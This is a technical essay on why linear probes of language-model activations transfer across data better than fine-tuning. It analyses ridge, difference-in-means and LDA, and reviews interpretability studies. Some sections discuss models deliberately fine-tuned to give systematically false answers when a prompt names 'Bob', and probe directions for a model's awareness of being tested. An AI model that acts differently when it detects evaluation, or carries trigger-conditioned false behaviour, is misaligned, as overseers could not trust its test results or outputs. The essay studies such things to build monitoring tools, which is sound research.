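The solution is w = a(1 − e^(−ts)). Ridge regression gives w = a · s/(s + λ) in the same direction. If λ = 1/t, both formulas depend only on the product ts:

| ts | Share of full weight, stopping at time t | Share of full weight, ridge with λ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 91% |

Early stopping doesn't match ridge exactly, but Ali and colleagues proved that at every stopping time t, its expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with λ = 1/t. When both methods use their best settings and the error is averaged over possible true weights, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22. The proof makes almost no assumptions about the activations, but it covers only least squares. Logistic regression behaves similarly early in training, because the sigmoid σ is nearly linear when scores are near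 zero.

A probe trained for 100 steps of size 0.01 has t = 1, so it resembles ridge with λ = 1. It has nearly finished learning along directions with a variance of 10 and barely started along those with a variance of 0.01. Early stopping therefore favors high-variance directions. This helps if the concept lies along one of them and the source-specific cue doesn't, and hurts if the reverse is true. A later section covers the experiments on early stopping.

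### The first step is difference-in-means

At the extreme of early stopping is a probe that takes a single step. Let yᵢ be 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The gradient of the average logistic loss is

(1/n) Σ (σ(w · hᵢ) − yᵢ) hᵢ

At w = 0, every predicted probability is 1/2. The bracket is then −1/2 for each positive example and +1/2 for each negative one. If the classes are equal in size, each has n/2 examples, and a step of size η against the gradient gives

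w = (η/4)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the positive and negative examples. This is exactly the difference-in-means direction, as *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) also derives. The constant term doesn't move on this step, because the −1/2s and +1/2s cancel. With unequal classes the result still holds if we first subtract the overall mean from every activation. For a classifier that compares pairs of responses, as in GENIES, the first step is the average of the preferred activation minus the other one, which is again μ₁ − μ₀.

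All examples affect the weights equally in this first step. After that, examples near the boundary affect them more than examples the probe already classifies confidently. Training therefore moves the probe from a direction set by the class averages towards one set by the hardest examples.

### The path from difference-in-means to linear discriminant analysis

Ridge regression traces out a similar path, and its directions have an exact formula. Let W be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how activations vary around the mean of their own class. Write δ for μ₁ − μ₀. After centring the activations, the ridge weights satisfy

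(T + λI)w = cδ

where T is the total covariance, I is the identity matrix and c is a positive number that affects only the scale. The total covariance is the within-class part plus a part due to the gap between the means, T = W + kδδᵀ, with k = 1/4 for equal classes. Substituting and moving the last part to the right gives

(W + λI)w = (c − k(δ · w))δ

The bracket on the right is just a number, and it turns out to be positive. The direction of w is therefore

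(W + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

When λ is very large, W hardly matters, and the direction is difference-in-means. When λ is zero, the direction is W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Unlike difference-in-means, LDA gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot, and it accounts for correlations between features.

With fewer examples than dimensions, W has no inverse, because in some directions the training examples don't vary around their class means. As λ shrinks towards zero, the ridge probe goes from a plain average at large λ to relying entirely on those directions. In that limit it memorizes the training set perfectly, giving every positive example one identical score and every negative example another. This is the minimum-norm fit again, for centred data.

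A larger penalty doesn't always make a probe more robust. Suppose the activation consists of two features, instruction-following and length, which vary independently within each class, and the target data reverses the relation between length and quality.

| | Concept weaker but more consistent | Concept stronger but noisier |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between class means: concept, length | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
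| Within-class variance: concept, length | 0.1, 2 | 2, 0.1 |
| Difference-in-means weights | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| LDA weights | 10, 1 | 1, 10 |
| Average lead of good responses in the target, difference-in-means | −3 | 3 |
| Average lead of good responses in the target, LDA | 8 | −8 |

In the left column, difference-in-means relies mostly on length and ranks target responses backwards, while LDA ranks them correctly. In the right column, the results are reversed. The sign changes at λ ≈ 0.53 in both cases. Regularization moves the probe towards features with a large gap between the class means, whether or not those features carry over to the target responses.

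This helps explain the earlier finding that whitening can make probes more robust. If we whiten the activations using W and then apply difference-in-means, we get exactly LDA on the original activations, so whitening helps in cases like the left column.

### How much difference-in-means can memorize

We can estimate how far difference-in-means restrains a probe by giving it labels that mean nothing. Suppose there are n activations with mean zero and covariance S, and a coin flip decides whether each label yᵢ is +1 or −1. Up to scale, the difference-in-means direction is

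w = (1/n) Σ yⱼhⱼ

The probe classifies training example i correctly if yᵢ(w · hᵢ) is positive. Separating the example's own contribution to w from everyone else's gives

yᵢ(w · hᵢ) = |hᵢ|²/n + (1/n) Σ yᵢyⱼ(hⱼ · hᵢ), summed over j ≠ i

The own contribution, |hᵢ|²/n, is always positive. It is what lets the probe memorize, and it averages tr(S)/n, where tr(S) is the sum of the variances over all principal directions. The remaining sum is noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Each product hⱼ · hᵢ has variance tr(S²), the sum of the squared variances, so the noise has a standard deviation of about √(n tr(S²))/n. Dividing the average own contribution by the size of the noise gives √(d_eff/n), where

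d_eff = (tr S)²/tr(S²)

is the effective dimension of the activations. The probability of fitting a training example is therefore about

Φ(√(d_eff/n))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. On fresh examples there is no own contribution, so accuracy is 50%.

| Effective dimension | Accuracy on 650 randomly labelled training examples |
|---|---|
| 6,656 | 99.9% |
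| 650 | 84% |
| 113 | 66% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 19 | 57% |

If the activations varied equally in all 6,656 dimensions, difference-in-means would memorize almost all the labels, but at an effective dimension of 50 it barely beats guessing. A minimum-norm or fully trained logistic probe with the same number of weights still fits 100% of the labels at that effective dimension if the activations are linearly independent.

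The formula assumes that the examples are independent, the classes are equal in size, and the noise is normally distributed. It also replaces each example's squared length and noise with their averages. These averages are least reliable when one direction holds nearly all the variance, because the noise then differs greatly between examples. The formula also leaves out how mass mean shift chooses its 48 heads from 3,120. That choice uses the source labels a second time, which gives the method some extra ability to fit them.

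Effective dimension, also called the participation ratio, can be far below the number of dimensions in which activations vary. If one direction has a variance of 100 and 1,000 others have 0.1 each, the effective dimension is about 4. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured it in six language models with up to 7 billion parameters and found final-layer values from 1.2 to 113. Qwen2.5-7B, which has a width of 3,584, had an effective dimension of 19 at the final layer and only 1.02 at a middle layer. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained models with a width of 768 and found about ten effective dimensions in the middle layers and seventy or more at the last. Those models are similar in size and design to GPT-2 small, for which Quemy found a final-layer value of 1.4, so the number also seems to depend on how a model was trained or on exactly where it is measured.

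Neither paper covers LLaMA-30B or measures the outputs of separate attention heads. But if LLaMA-30B's activations are at all similar to those in the papers, difference-in-means can memorize very little of a 650-example dataset. In that case, having more weights than examples would not rule out the capacity explanation, at least for this kind of probe.

The choice of method would matter much less if effective dimension were very high. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) identifies conditions under which the max-margin and minimum-norm solutions coincide. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, 2021) proves that, for independent features, this requires the dimension to grow faster than linearly with the number of examples. Difference-in-means gives nearly the same direction when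 d_eff is far larger than n, because different training activations are then nearly perpendicular and similar in length, which makes XXᵀ close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The minimum-norm solution Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y is then nearly proportional to Xᵀy, which is the difference-in-means direction when the classes are equal in size. With 650 examples, measured activations are far from this regime, so these probes can point in different directions.

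### Why the success of difference-in-means is ambiguous

Difference-in-means is the most heavily regularized probe on the ridge path, and it is also a natural way to estimate a concept direction. Suppose a model represents a concept by adding a vector u to the activation when the concept is present and subtracting u when it is absent, and everything else in the activation is unrelated to the label. Subtracting one class average from the other then cancels everything else and leaves 2u. LDA gives W⁻¹u, which usually points in a different direction, because LDA finds the direction that best separates the source examples.

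Let the activation have two numbers. The first is +1 for good responses and −1 for bad ones, plus noise. The second is only noise. Suppose that both noises have a variance of 1 and that they have a correlation of 0.9 in the source, perhaps because the topic of a response affects both. Difference-in-means has weights (1, 0) and reads the first number alone. LDA has weights proportional to (1, −0.9), using the second number to cancel the noise in the first. If the correlation is −0.9 in the target, the cancellation makes the noise worse:

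| Probe | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 84% | 84% |
| LDA | 99% | 71% |

These figures assume normally distributed noise and unlimited training data, so the probes are not overfitting a sample. Difference-in-means does worse on the source and better on the target, which is the pattern that the competing explanations are meant to account for. On the capacity explanation, it does better on the target because regularization stopped it from exploiting a correlation specific to the source, while on the concept-direction explanation, the reason is that it found u. Both are correct descriptions of the same weights.

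In the main transfer test by Mallen and colleagues, difference-in-means recovered 69% of the available performance gap, compared with 68% for logistic regression and 60% for LDA. This ordering is also consistent with either explanation.

But strong regularization doesn't by itself make a probe favour directions that the model uses. Difference-in-means memorizes little because the noise from random labels falls mainly along a few high-variance directions, which may have little effect on the model's output. Quemy tested this in GPT-2 small by adding vectors of equal length to its final-layer activations. Vectors along the eight directions of highest variance changed the next-token distribution by 0.12 nats (a unit of difference between distributions), compared with 0.56 for random directions and 6.0 for the eight directions chosen for their effect on the output. A low effective dimension can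 therefore explain why a probe fits random labels poorly, but it doesn't imply that the probe has found something the model uses.

Increasing the penalty on an ordinary logistic or least-squares probe limits what the probe can fit, but it also turns the probe towards μ₁ − μ₀. Whenever μ₁ − μ₀ is a good estimate of the concept, the capacity and concept-direction explanations therefore both predict better transfer, so an improvement would not show which explanation is right.

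## The case that probes find a direction the model already uses

Language models learn by predicting text, and whether a statement is true often affects what comes after it. A model that tracked truth in the same way for every topic could reuse the same computation throughout its training data. According to the concept explanation, the original training therefore leaves the model with a direction that works in many contexts, and a probe's few hundred labels are needed only to identify it.

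One argument for this view is that limiting a probe's capacity can only rule out classifiers, not add information to the activations. In the earlier example, the limit stops a linear probe from using the product fq, but the probe succeeds on the target only because the activation also contains i, the instruction-following feature. Something in the model therefore has to stay informative when the data change. According to the concept explanation, it is a single direction, and labels from one context are enough to find it.

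The concept direction alone doesn't yet explain why fine-tuning generalizes worse, since a fine-tuned classifier could use the same direction. We also have to assume that fine-tuning strengthens misleading cues or damages the concept direction, which experiments on probes alone can't test.

Researchers can test three other predictions of the concept-direction explanation. A probe that has found a shared direction should work in contexts it wasn't trained on. Probes trained on different data should point in roughly the same direction. And changing activations along that direction should change what the model does. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) treats accurate prediction as evidence only of correlation. To show that the model uses a direction, it calls for experiments that push activations along the direction, remove it, or remove the concept and then restore the direction.

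### A few examples, many topics

Zou and colleagues claim that language models have a "consistent internal concept" of truth. In their original version of LAT, they ask the model how truthful a statement is and record the activation at the last token. They then take differences between pairs of activations and find the direction along which these differences vary most. They use labels only to choose the layer and the sign of the direction.

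They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, choosing the answer the model rated most probable was right 32% of the time on average. Asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words raised this average to 47%, and reading the LAT direction raised it to between 57% and 61%. The three sets of examples used to find the direction gave similar results, although one came from a science exam and another was a few question-and-answer pairs that a model had written.

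Zou and colleagues conclude that the performance "is not a result of overfitting". This is plausible, but the capacity explanation predicts it too, because choosing a layer and a sign in a 40-layer model means choosing among only 80 classifiers. Similar accuracy also doesn't show that the three directions were the same.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested transfer between topics more directly. They trained probes on simple true and false statements, using LLaMA-2's activations at each statement's final punctuation mark. They chose this position because, when they copied activations from a true statement into the model's run on a false one, the activations there affected whether the model labeled the statement true.

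Probes trained only on comparisons between numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. This held for every probing method tested on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. The two kinds of statement share little vocabulary or subject matter, so a probe could hardly have succeeded by using a quirk of the number statements.

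The truth probes were using something beyond the probability of the text. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training other probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claim. These probes did well where true statements were also the probable ones, but worse than chance on negated statements, where truth and probability were negatively correlated. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" was France.

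The directions agreed less consistently than the transfer results might suggest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements that one number is larger than another lay in the opposite direction from true statements that one is smaller, but in the 70-billion-parameter model both lay in the same direction. Statements about cities and their negations shifted similarly across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, separating in opposite directions in early layers, then along perpendicular ones, and finally along a common one.

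Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models and earlier layers represent features such as close association, which links "Beijing" to "China" whether or not the sentence contains "not". This feature correlates positively with truth for ordinary statements and negatively for negated ones. Training on both kinds improved transfer, as we would expect if it stopped the probe from using association. So labels from one context may be enough to find a truth direction in a large model, but in a smaller one the probe can find a feature such as association instead.

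This evidence also concerns factual truth, and Marks and Tegmark exclude compliance with instructions from their definition of truth. Clymer and colleagues tested instruction-following in GENIES and found that the best probe's direction was often largely unrelated to the concept. A model could therefore have a good direction for truth without having an equally good one for instruction-following.

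### Models trained to err when the prompt names Bob

A probe trained to detect truth might instead detect what the model is about to output, because the two usually agree. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" models whose output can differ from the truth in a known way. They wrote 12 datasets of two-choice questions, each with a set of correct answers and a set of systematic errors. Under the erroneous rule in the addition dataset, a sum counts as correct only if its first digit is one too high. In another dataset, a city counts as being in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is positive.

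The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow the erroneous rule when it contained "Bob". Mallen and colleagues trained eight base models, of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each dataset, which gave 96 quirky models. They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. Harder arithmetic questions have larger numbers, and harder questions about cities concern less populous places.

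On Alice's questions, the model's output matches the correct answer, so a probe that reads either one fits the source data. On Bob's questions, a probe that reads the output gives the wrong answer whenever Bob does. The test therefore works like the response-length example, except that the misleading cue is the model's output.

Mallen and colleagues measured success as

share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

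The ceiling is the AUROC that a probe trained with correct labels reaches on Alice's hard questions, which averaged 0.87. The floor is the AUROC that a probe trained on Bob's erroneous labels reaches on Bob's hard questions when scored against the correct answers, which averaged 0.53. A share of 0 means that a probe finds the truth no better than one trained to predict Bob's labels, and a share of 1 means that it does as well on Alice's hard questions as one trained with correct labels.

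| Method | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | Alice to Bob, all difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Difference-in-means on contrast pairs | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The contrast-pair methods append each possible answer to the question and read both activations. The best one reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions without training on any prompt that named Bob. The supervised versions have twice as many weights as probes that read a single activation, yet they transferred better. However, the extra activations also carry different information.

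The results behind these averages vary a lot between datasets. On a set of science questions, logistic regression recovered only 0.43 of the gap. For the questions about capital cities and book authors, the floor and ceiling were so close that the shares recovered are almost meaningless, and some of those shares are far below zero. The averages exclude the population dataset because its easy questions all had the same answer.

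Probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts also transferred to Alice's prompts, where they still followed Bob's rule rather than the model's output. The model can therefore represent a mistaken rule, as well as the truth, with a direction that persists across contexts. A probe will find that direction if its training labels follow the mistaken rule.

Fine-tuning may have made these representations unusually easy to read. Mallen and colleagues used rank-8 LoRA to change the models as little as they could, but acknowledge that it probably overwrote some natural circuitry. They also note that each quirky model learned only one narrow task, so its representations shared space with little other new knowledge. They consider it implausible that an ordinary model keeps every persona's knowledge available in every context. Random directions also sometimes transferred well in these models, as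 a later section describes, so the shares don't all reflect what the probes learned.

Mallen and colleagues compared models made quirky with LoRA to models made quirky by updating all the weights. Difference-in-means recovered 0.68 of the gap in the LoRA models and 0.57 in the fully fine-tuned ones, while logistic regression recovered 0.68 and 0.63. The classifier was a linear probe in both cases, and the difference was in how the model it read had been fine-tuned. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether a fine-tuned classifier generalizes better when its rank is low.

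### The same probe at different layers

Mallen and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer. On Bob's prompts, logistic regression probes in middle layers usually matched the truth, while those in later layers sometimes matched the model's false output. The probes used the same weight penalty and the same examples, and activations have the same width at every layer of a model. By Cover's count, probes at different layers can therefore separate the same number of labellings, provided the activations are in general position. Capacity in this sense can't explain why the results differ between layers.

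Defenders of the capacity explanation could answer that regularization has different effects at different layers. Quemy found that effective dimension varies with depth. In later layers, the model's output may lie along a high-variance direction that a regularized probe favours. This is plausible, but it attributes the change to what the model represents strongly at each layer, which is most of what the concept explanation claims.

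The result also complicates the concept explanation, because truth is still represented in the later layers. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes with correct labels on Bob's own prompts, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.862 on final-layer activations, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. A direction for truth was available there, but training on Alice's labels didn't reliably find it. Truth and another feature fit the output equally well, so which one the probe learned depended on which was easier to use.

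Anyone using such a probe therefore has to pick a layer without knowing how it will behave on the target. Mallen and colleagues propose the earliest layer l at which

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

with both AUROCs measured on fresh source examples. If the best layer scores 0.90, for example, the rule picks the first layer to reach 0.88. The rule uses no target labels, but they chose it partly because they had already observed that middle layers transferred better in these experiments. The shares in the table, which all use this rule, may therefore be somewhat optimistic.

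### Two theorems about difference-in-means

Nora Belrose, a co-author of the quirky-models study, gave two arguments for difference-in-means in *Diff-in-means concept editing is worst-case optimal* (2023), a post for the research group EleutherAI. Let δ again be the difference between the class means. Call a linear classifier admissible if its average loss is lower than that of the best constant guess. The first theorem states that every admissible classifier, with weights β, satisfies

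β · δ > 0

To see why, suppose that β · δ is zero or negative, so the average score of positive examples is no higher than that of negative ones. With a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, replacing every score with its class average can't increase the average loss. Moving both class averages to the overall average can't increase it either, because the positive scores rise or stay the same and the negative scores fall or stay the same. Every example then has the same score, so the original classifier was no better than a constant guess.

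The second argument is about editing activations. Suppose the model has its own linear readout β for something related to our labels. We don't know β, but we assume it is admissible. Adding a small multiple of a unit vector u to an activation changes the model's readout in proportion to u · β. By the theorem, the smallest change across all admissible β is largest when u points in the direction of δ.

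Suppose δ = (1, 0), u = (0.8, 0.6), and the model's readout β is proportional to (1, −10). An edit along δ moves the readout the right way, but an edit along u moves it the wrong way, because u · β is proportional to 0.8 − 6 = −5.2. An edit along any direction other than δ moves some admissible readout the wrong way, but an edit along δ never does, even if our labels capture the model's concept only roughly.

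These theorems don't establish that difference-in-means will classify target examples correctly. EleutherAI's post says they help explain why editing works, and leaves the robustness of difference-in-means as a classifier to future work. The theorems apply equally to misleading cues. If good source responses are all short, a readout for length is admissible, so adding δ lowers the length readout as well as raising the compliance readout. An edit along δ could therefore change the model's behaviour even if the model used only length.

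### Edits along the direction

Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labelled statements about Spanish words, then asked whether a third was true. They edited the model's activations by adding the probe's direction for false statements and subtracting it for true ones. In the table, 0 means the edit had no effect on the model's answer, and 1 means that, on average, the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuine true ones, or the reverse.

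| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference-in-means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Likely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely text, difference-in-means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction computed from statements about cities could make the model accept false translations. This is much stronger evidence than transfer alone, because it shows that activations along the direction affect the model's answers on an unrelated topic.

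The direction for likely text, in the last row of the table, had large effects even though it classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because true translations are also much more probable than false ones, but they list the effect among the questions they couldn't answer. Whatever the cause, a successful edit doesn't show that the direction represents truth specifically.

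Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made probes more accurate on the Spanish words, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it reduced the causal effect of the difference-in-means edit from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements.

Marks and Tegmark scaled their edits in a way that favored difference-in-means over logistic regression. They made each edit just long enough to raise the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. For difference-in-means, this means adding δ. For a probe whose direction is at an angle θ to δ, the edit has length |δ| cos θ, which at 60° is half the length of δ. Some of the difference between the methods may therefore come from the size of the edits.

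Mallen and colleagues ran a related experiment on the quirky models. They reflected each activation h through the average activation μ, along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − 2[(h − μ) · w]w

where w has length 1. If an activation was 3 units above average along w, it ended up 3 units below, and nothing else changed. They found that reflecting along difference-in-means affected the model's output much more than reflecting along the directions from logistic regression or discriminant analysis, though the effects were erratic in early layers.

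Difference-in-means again has a geometric advantage. Reflecting along δ exactly reverses the gap between the class means. If a probe's direction w is at 80° to δ, reflecting along w leaves 94% of the gap in its original direction, because 1 − 2cos²80° ≈ 0.94. Logistic regression and discriminant analysis often find directions far from δ because they adjust for noise, so reflecting along those directions may leave most of the difference between the classes in place.

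The effects were also fairly small in the middle layers, where difference-in-means transferred best. If a probe transfers because it reads a direction the model uses, we would expect edits to work in the same layers. Mallen and colleagues suggest that reflected activations may be so unusual that errors build up over the remaining layers. That could explain the weak effect, but the experiment still provides little support for the concept explanation in the middle layers, where that support is most needed.

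Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, question how much successful edits reveal about where a model represents something. They propose judging a location by the effect of the best possible edit there, and adapt model-training techniques to find that edit.

### Removing the direction

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, tried removal instead. They trained probes to tell which of two texts a language model should prefer, and a later section covers their comparison with fine-tuning. To find out whether the model itself relied on the probe's direction p, they replaced the last token's activation x after every layer with

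x′ = x − [(x · p)/(p · p)]p

Maiya and colleagues set the component along p to zero and left everything perpendicular to it unchanged. They then asked the model to compare pairs of chatbot answers in the ordinary way, by choosing "1" or "2". Across five models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, the F1 score changed by between −0.01 and +0.03. They take this as evidence that the probes had not found features the models use to make such judgements.

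Removing a probe's direction may not change the model's judgement, because a space with thousands of dimensions probably contains many good linear classifiers and a probe finds only one. The theory of concept erasure supports this explanation. According to EleutherAI's post, removing all linear information about a yes-or-no concept requires neutralizing δ, the difference between the class means, and a follow-up post extends the worst-case argument from editing to erasure. If the probe's direction is at 80° to δ, removing it leaves a gap between the class means that is 98% as large as before, which the model could still use.

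The other possible reason is that the probes and the ablation apply at different points in the text. Maiya and colleagues trained their probes on activations at the token that states a choice, as in "the better answer is Choice 1", but ran the ablation when the model was about to make a choice. The probes may therefore have detected agreement with a choice already in the text, which may not involve the same features as choosing.

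Both replies are reasonable, but the first weakens the concept-direction explanation. If many directions work and the model doesn't depend on the one the probe found, then the probe can't have succeeded because it found the direction the model uses. It could still be true that the model computes features that stay informative across contexts, whether or not it relies on the particular combination a probe reads. This weaker claim would be enough to explain transfer. The ablation doesn't favour the capacity explanation either, since it didn't vary how much the probes could fit.

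### Directions that change with the data or the prompt

The same study tested whether probes trained on different data have similar directions. Maiya and colleagues trained supervised and unsupervised probes for Llama 3.1 70B on each of six datasets, which ranged from news summaries to the order of events in a story. The supervised probes' directions were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities centred around zero. The unsupervised probes, which take the main direction of variation between contrast pairs, mostly had similarities above 0.7 once their signs were aligned.

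The supervised probes nevertheless transferred, with F1 scores from 0.58 to 0.99 on datasets they hadn't trained on. This is possible because cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, while a probe's scores depend mostly on directions in which activations vary a lot. Suppose two probes each have a cosine of 0.2 with a shared direction u and are otherwise unrelated. Their cosine with each other is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But if activations have 100 times as much variance along u as along each probe's remaining direction, u accounts for about 80% of the variance in each probe's scores. A low cosine therefore doesn't rule out a shared concept direction, though it counts against the simple prediction that different data yield the same probe.

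The unsupervised probes transferred better, usually with F1 scores above 0.75. Maiya and colleagues suggest that supervised probes use information specific to their own dataset, which pulls their directions away from a general feature of judgement. But the better transfer doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because an unsupervised probe also has almost no capacity to fit labels. The directions it finds on different datasets might agree partly because all six datasets used the same sentence pattern to state a choice.

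*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how strong such an effect can be. Noël studied directions for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model recognizes that someone is testing it. Researchers usually compute such a direction by difference-in-means, comparing prompts that announce a test with prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, put the same tasks in all of them, and computed a direction for every pair of test and ordinary-use framings, which gave 36 directions for each of ten models.

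When he computed directions from separate halves of the tasks, two directions from the same pair of framings had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37. He estimates that 27% of the variation in direction was common to all the framings, 40% was specific to the test framing, and 32% was specific to the ordinary one. This implies a cosine of about 0.27 between two directions with no framing in common. The 0.37 average is higher because it includes pairs that share a framing.

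The choice of framings also changed whether detection improved or worsened with model size. Across four sizes of one model family, the correlation between size and how well the direction detected test prompts ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair.

These results weaken the argument from small samples. Noël found that one task was enough to recover a framing pair's direction with a cosine of 0.99, but the direction was stable because the wording was constant, and it changed when the wording did. The high cosine therefore doesn't show that the concept is clear enough to find from one example. Agreement between probes is informative only if their training prompts differ in ways that are irrelevant to the concept.

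Noël limits his conclusion to the method of estimation and doesn't deny that models represent being tested. He studied evaluation awareness and refusal rather than truth. His design is also hard for difference-in-means because, with one framing per class, every difference in wording is perfectly correlated with the label, so the direction has to include those differences.

A defender of the concept explanation can reply that varied prompts would remove much of this. If each direction is the sum of a common part and parts specific to its framings, a direction from one pair of framings has a cosine of about 0.52 with the common part. Averaging over six framings of each kind cuts the variance of the specific parts by a factor of six and raises the cosine to about 0.83. Marks and Tegmark's improvement from adding negated statements is consistent with this reply.

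Results from the quirky models suggest that some probes work better than others on varied prompts. On Mistral 7B, difference-in-means recovered 0.74 of the gap whether Mallen and colleagues used one question template or a mixture of ten or more. CCS fell from 0.67 with one template to −0.01 with the mixture. However, they trained and tested the probes on the same mixture, so this doesn't measure transfer from one template to another.

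Averaging also keeps whatever the prompts have in common, which may not be the concept. If every prompt that announces a test is more formal than every prompt that doesn't, the common direction will include formality, no matter how many prompts are averaged.

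## A third explanation: fine-tuning damages features that probes leave alone

The concept explanation still needs a reason why fine-tuning makes worse use of the concept direction than a probe does. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) offer one in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They argue that fine-tuning on a narrow source changes the model's features more for source examples than for others, while the output head adapts to the changed features. The head then no longer matches the features of target examples. A probe avoids this mismatch because the model's features stay frozen.

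On this view, the probe generalizes better because the model already has good features and training the probe leaves them unchanged. This explanation doesn't depend on how many labellings the probe can fit, or require the model to represent the concept along a single direction.

### How the mismatch arises

Kumar and colleagues analyse a model with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. The input x is a list of d numbers. A matrix B, which stands for the pretrained network, turns it into a shorter list of k features, and a head v turns the features into an output:

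f(x) = v · Bx

Probing trains v and keeps B at its pretrained value. Fine-tuning trains both by gradient descent on the squared error. Suppose a training example x has the correct output y, and let r = y − f(x) be the error. A small training step then makes these changes, up to a constant factor:

change in v = r Bx

change in B = r v xᵀ

For any other input u, the step changes the features by r v (x · u), which is zero if u is perpendicular to x. Fine-tuning therefore changes features only along directions that the source inputs span, and any input perpendicular to all of them keeps its pretrained features. But the model uses the same head for all inputs, and training fits that head to the source features as they change.

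Suppose the input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the model computes one feature, 3x₁ + 3x₂. The correct output is 20x₁ + 20x₂, so a head that multiplies the feature by 20/3 gives the right answer everywhere. All the source inputs lie along the first axis, so we can treat the training data as the single example (1, 0) with correct output 20.

A probe learns the head v = 20/3. Fine-tuning starts with v = 0 and feature weights b₁ = b₂ = 3. The head grows at a rate proportional to b₁, and b₁ grows at a rate proportional to v with the same constant, so b₁² − v² stays at 9. Training ends when vb₁ = 20, which gives v = 4 and b₁ = 5. The weight b₂ gets no gradient and stays at 3.

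| | Head | Feature weights | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Output for (−2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | | | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Probe | 20/3 | 3, 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning | 4 | 5, 3 | 20 | 12 | −4 |

Both methods fit the source perfectly, but fine-tuning gives 12 instead of 20 on the second axis. For (−2, 3), which mixes the two directions, fine-tuning's output has the wrong sign, so thresholding at zero would misclassify the point.

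"Damage" here means that after fine-tuning, the two parts of the feature no longer have the same scale, so no single head suits both. Fine-tuning hasn't erased anything about the second axis, and a new head of 20/3 would still give the right answer for (0, 1).

Stopping early doesn't help with (0, 1), because its output is 3v and v never exceeds 4. It could help with classification, though, because the output for (−2, 3) stays positive until b₁ passes 4.5.

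### What the theorem assumes

The general theorem extends the same argument to many features. It assumes that the correct output is a linear function of k ideal features and that the pretrained features are within a small distance ε of them. The source inputs must lie in a subspace with fewer than d − k dimensions, while the target inputs must vary in every direction. The theorem also assumes that the head starts at zero or at random values.

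Under these conditions, fine-tuning's target error stays above a fixed bound throughout training, except at some special angles between the features and the source subspace. If the source also spans more than k dimensions, the probe's target error becomes negligible relative to fine-tuning's as ε approaches zero.

The theorem guarantees very little about the size of the error. Suppose there are 100 features, the correct output has variance 1, the target inputs have variance 1 in every direction, and the head starts at zero. Even at the most favourable angle, the lower bound on the root-mean-square error is only 0.025 − ε. The real error can be much larger, as in the example, but the theorem doesn't show that it will be.

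Kumar and colleagues also prove that if the pretrained features are imperfect, fine-tuning almost surely has lower error than probing on fresh source examples. In that case no head on frozen features fits the source exactly, whereas fine-tuning can adjust the features until one does. Together, the two results predict that fine-tuning does better on the source and worse on the target, which is the pattern that needs explaining.

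The assumption that training inputs span only a subspace is hard to apply literally to language models. Each weight matrix receives an input for every token, so 650 responses of 100 tokens supply 65,000 inputs, which could easily span every direction at LLaMA-30B's width of 6,656. A weaker version of the argument may still hold, because activations vary little in most directions, so features would change slowly there.

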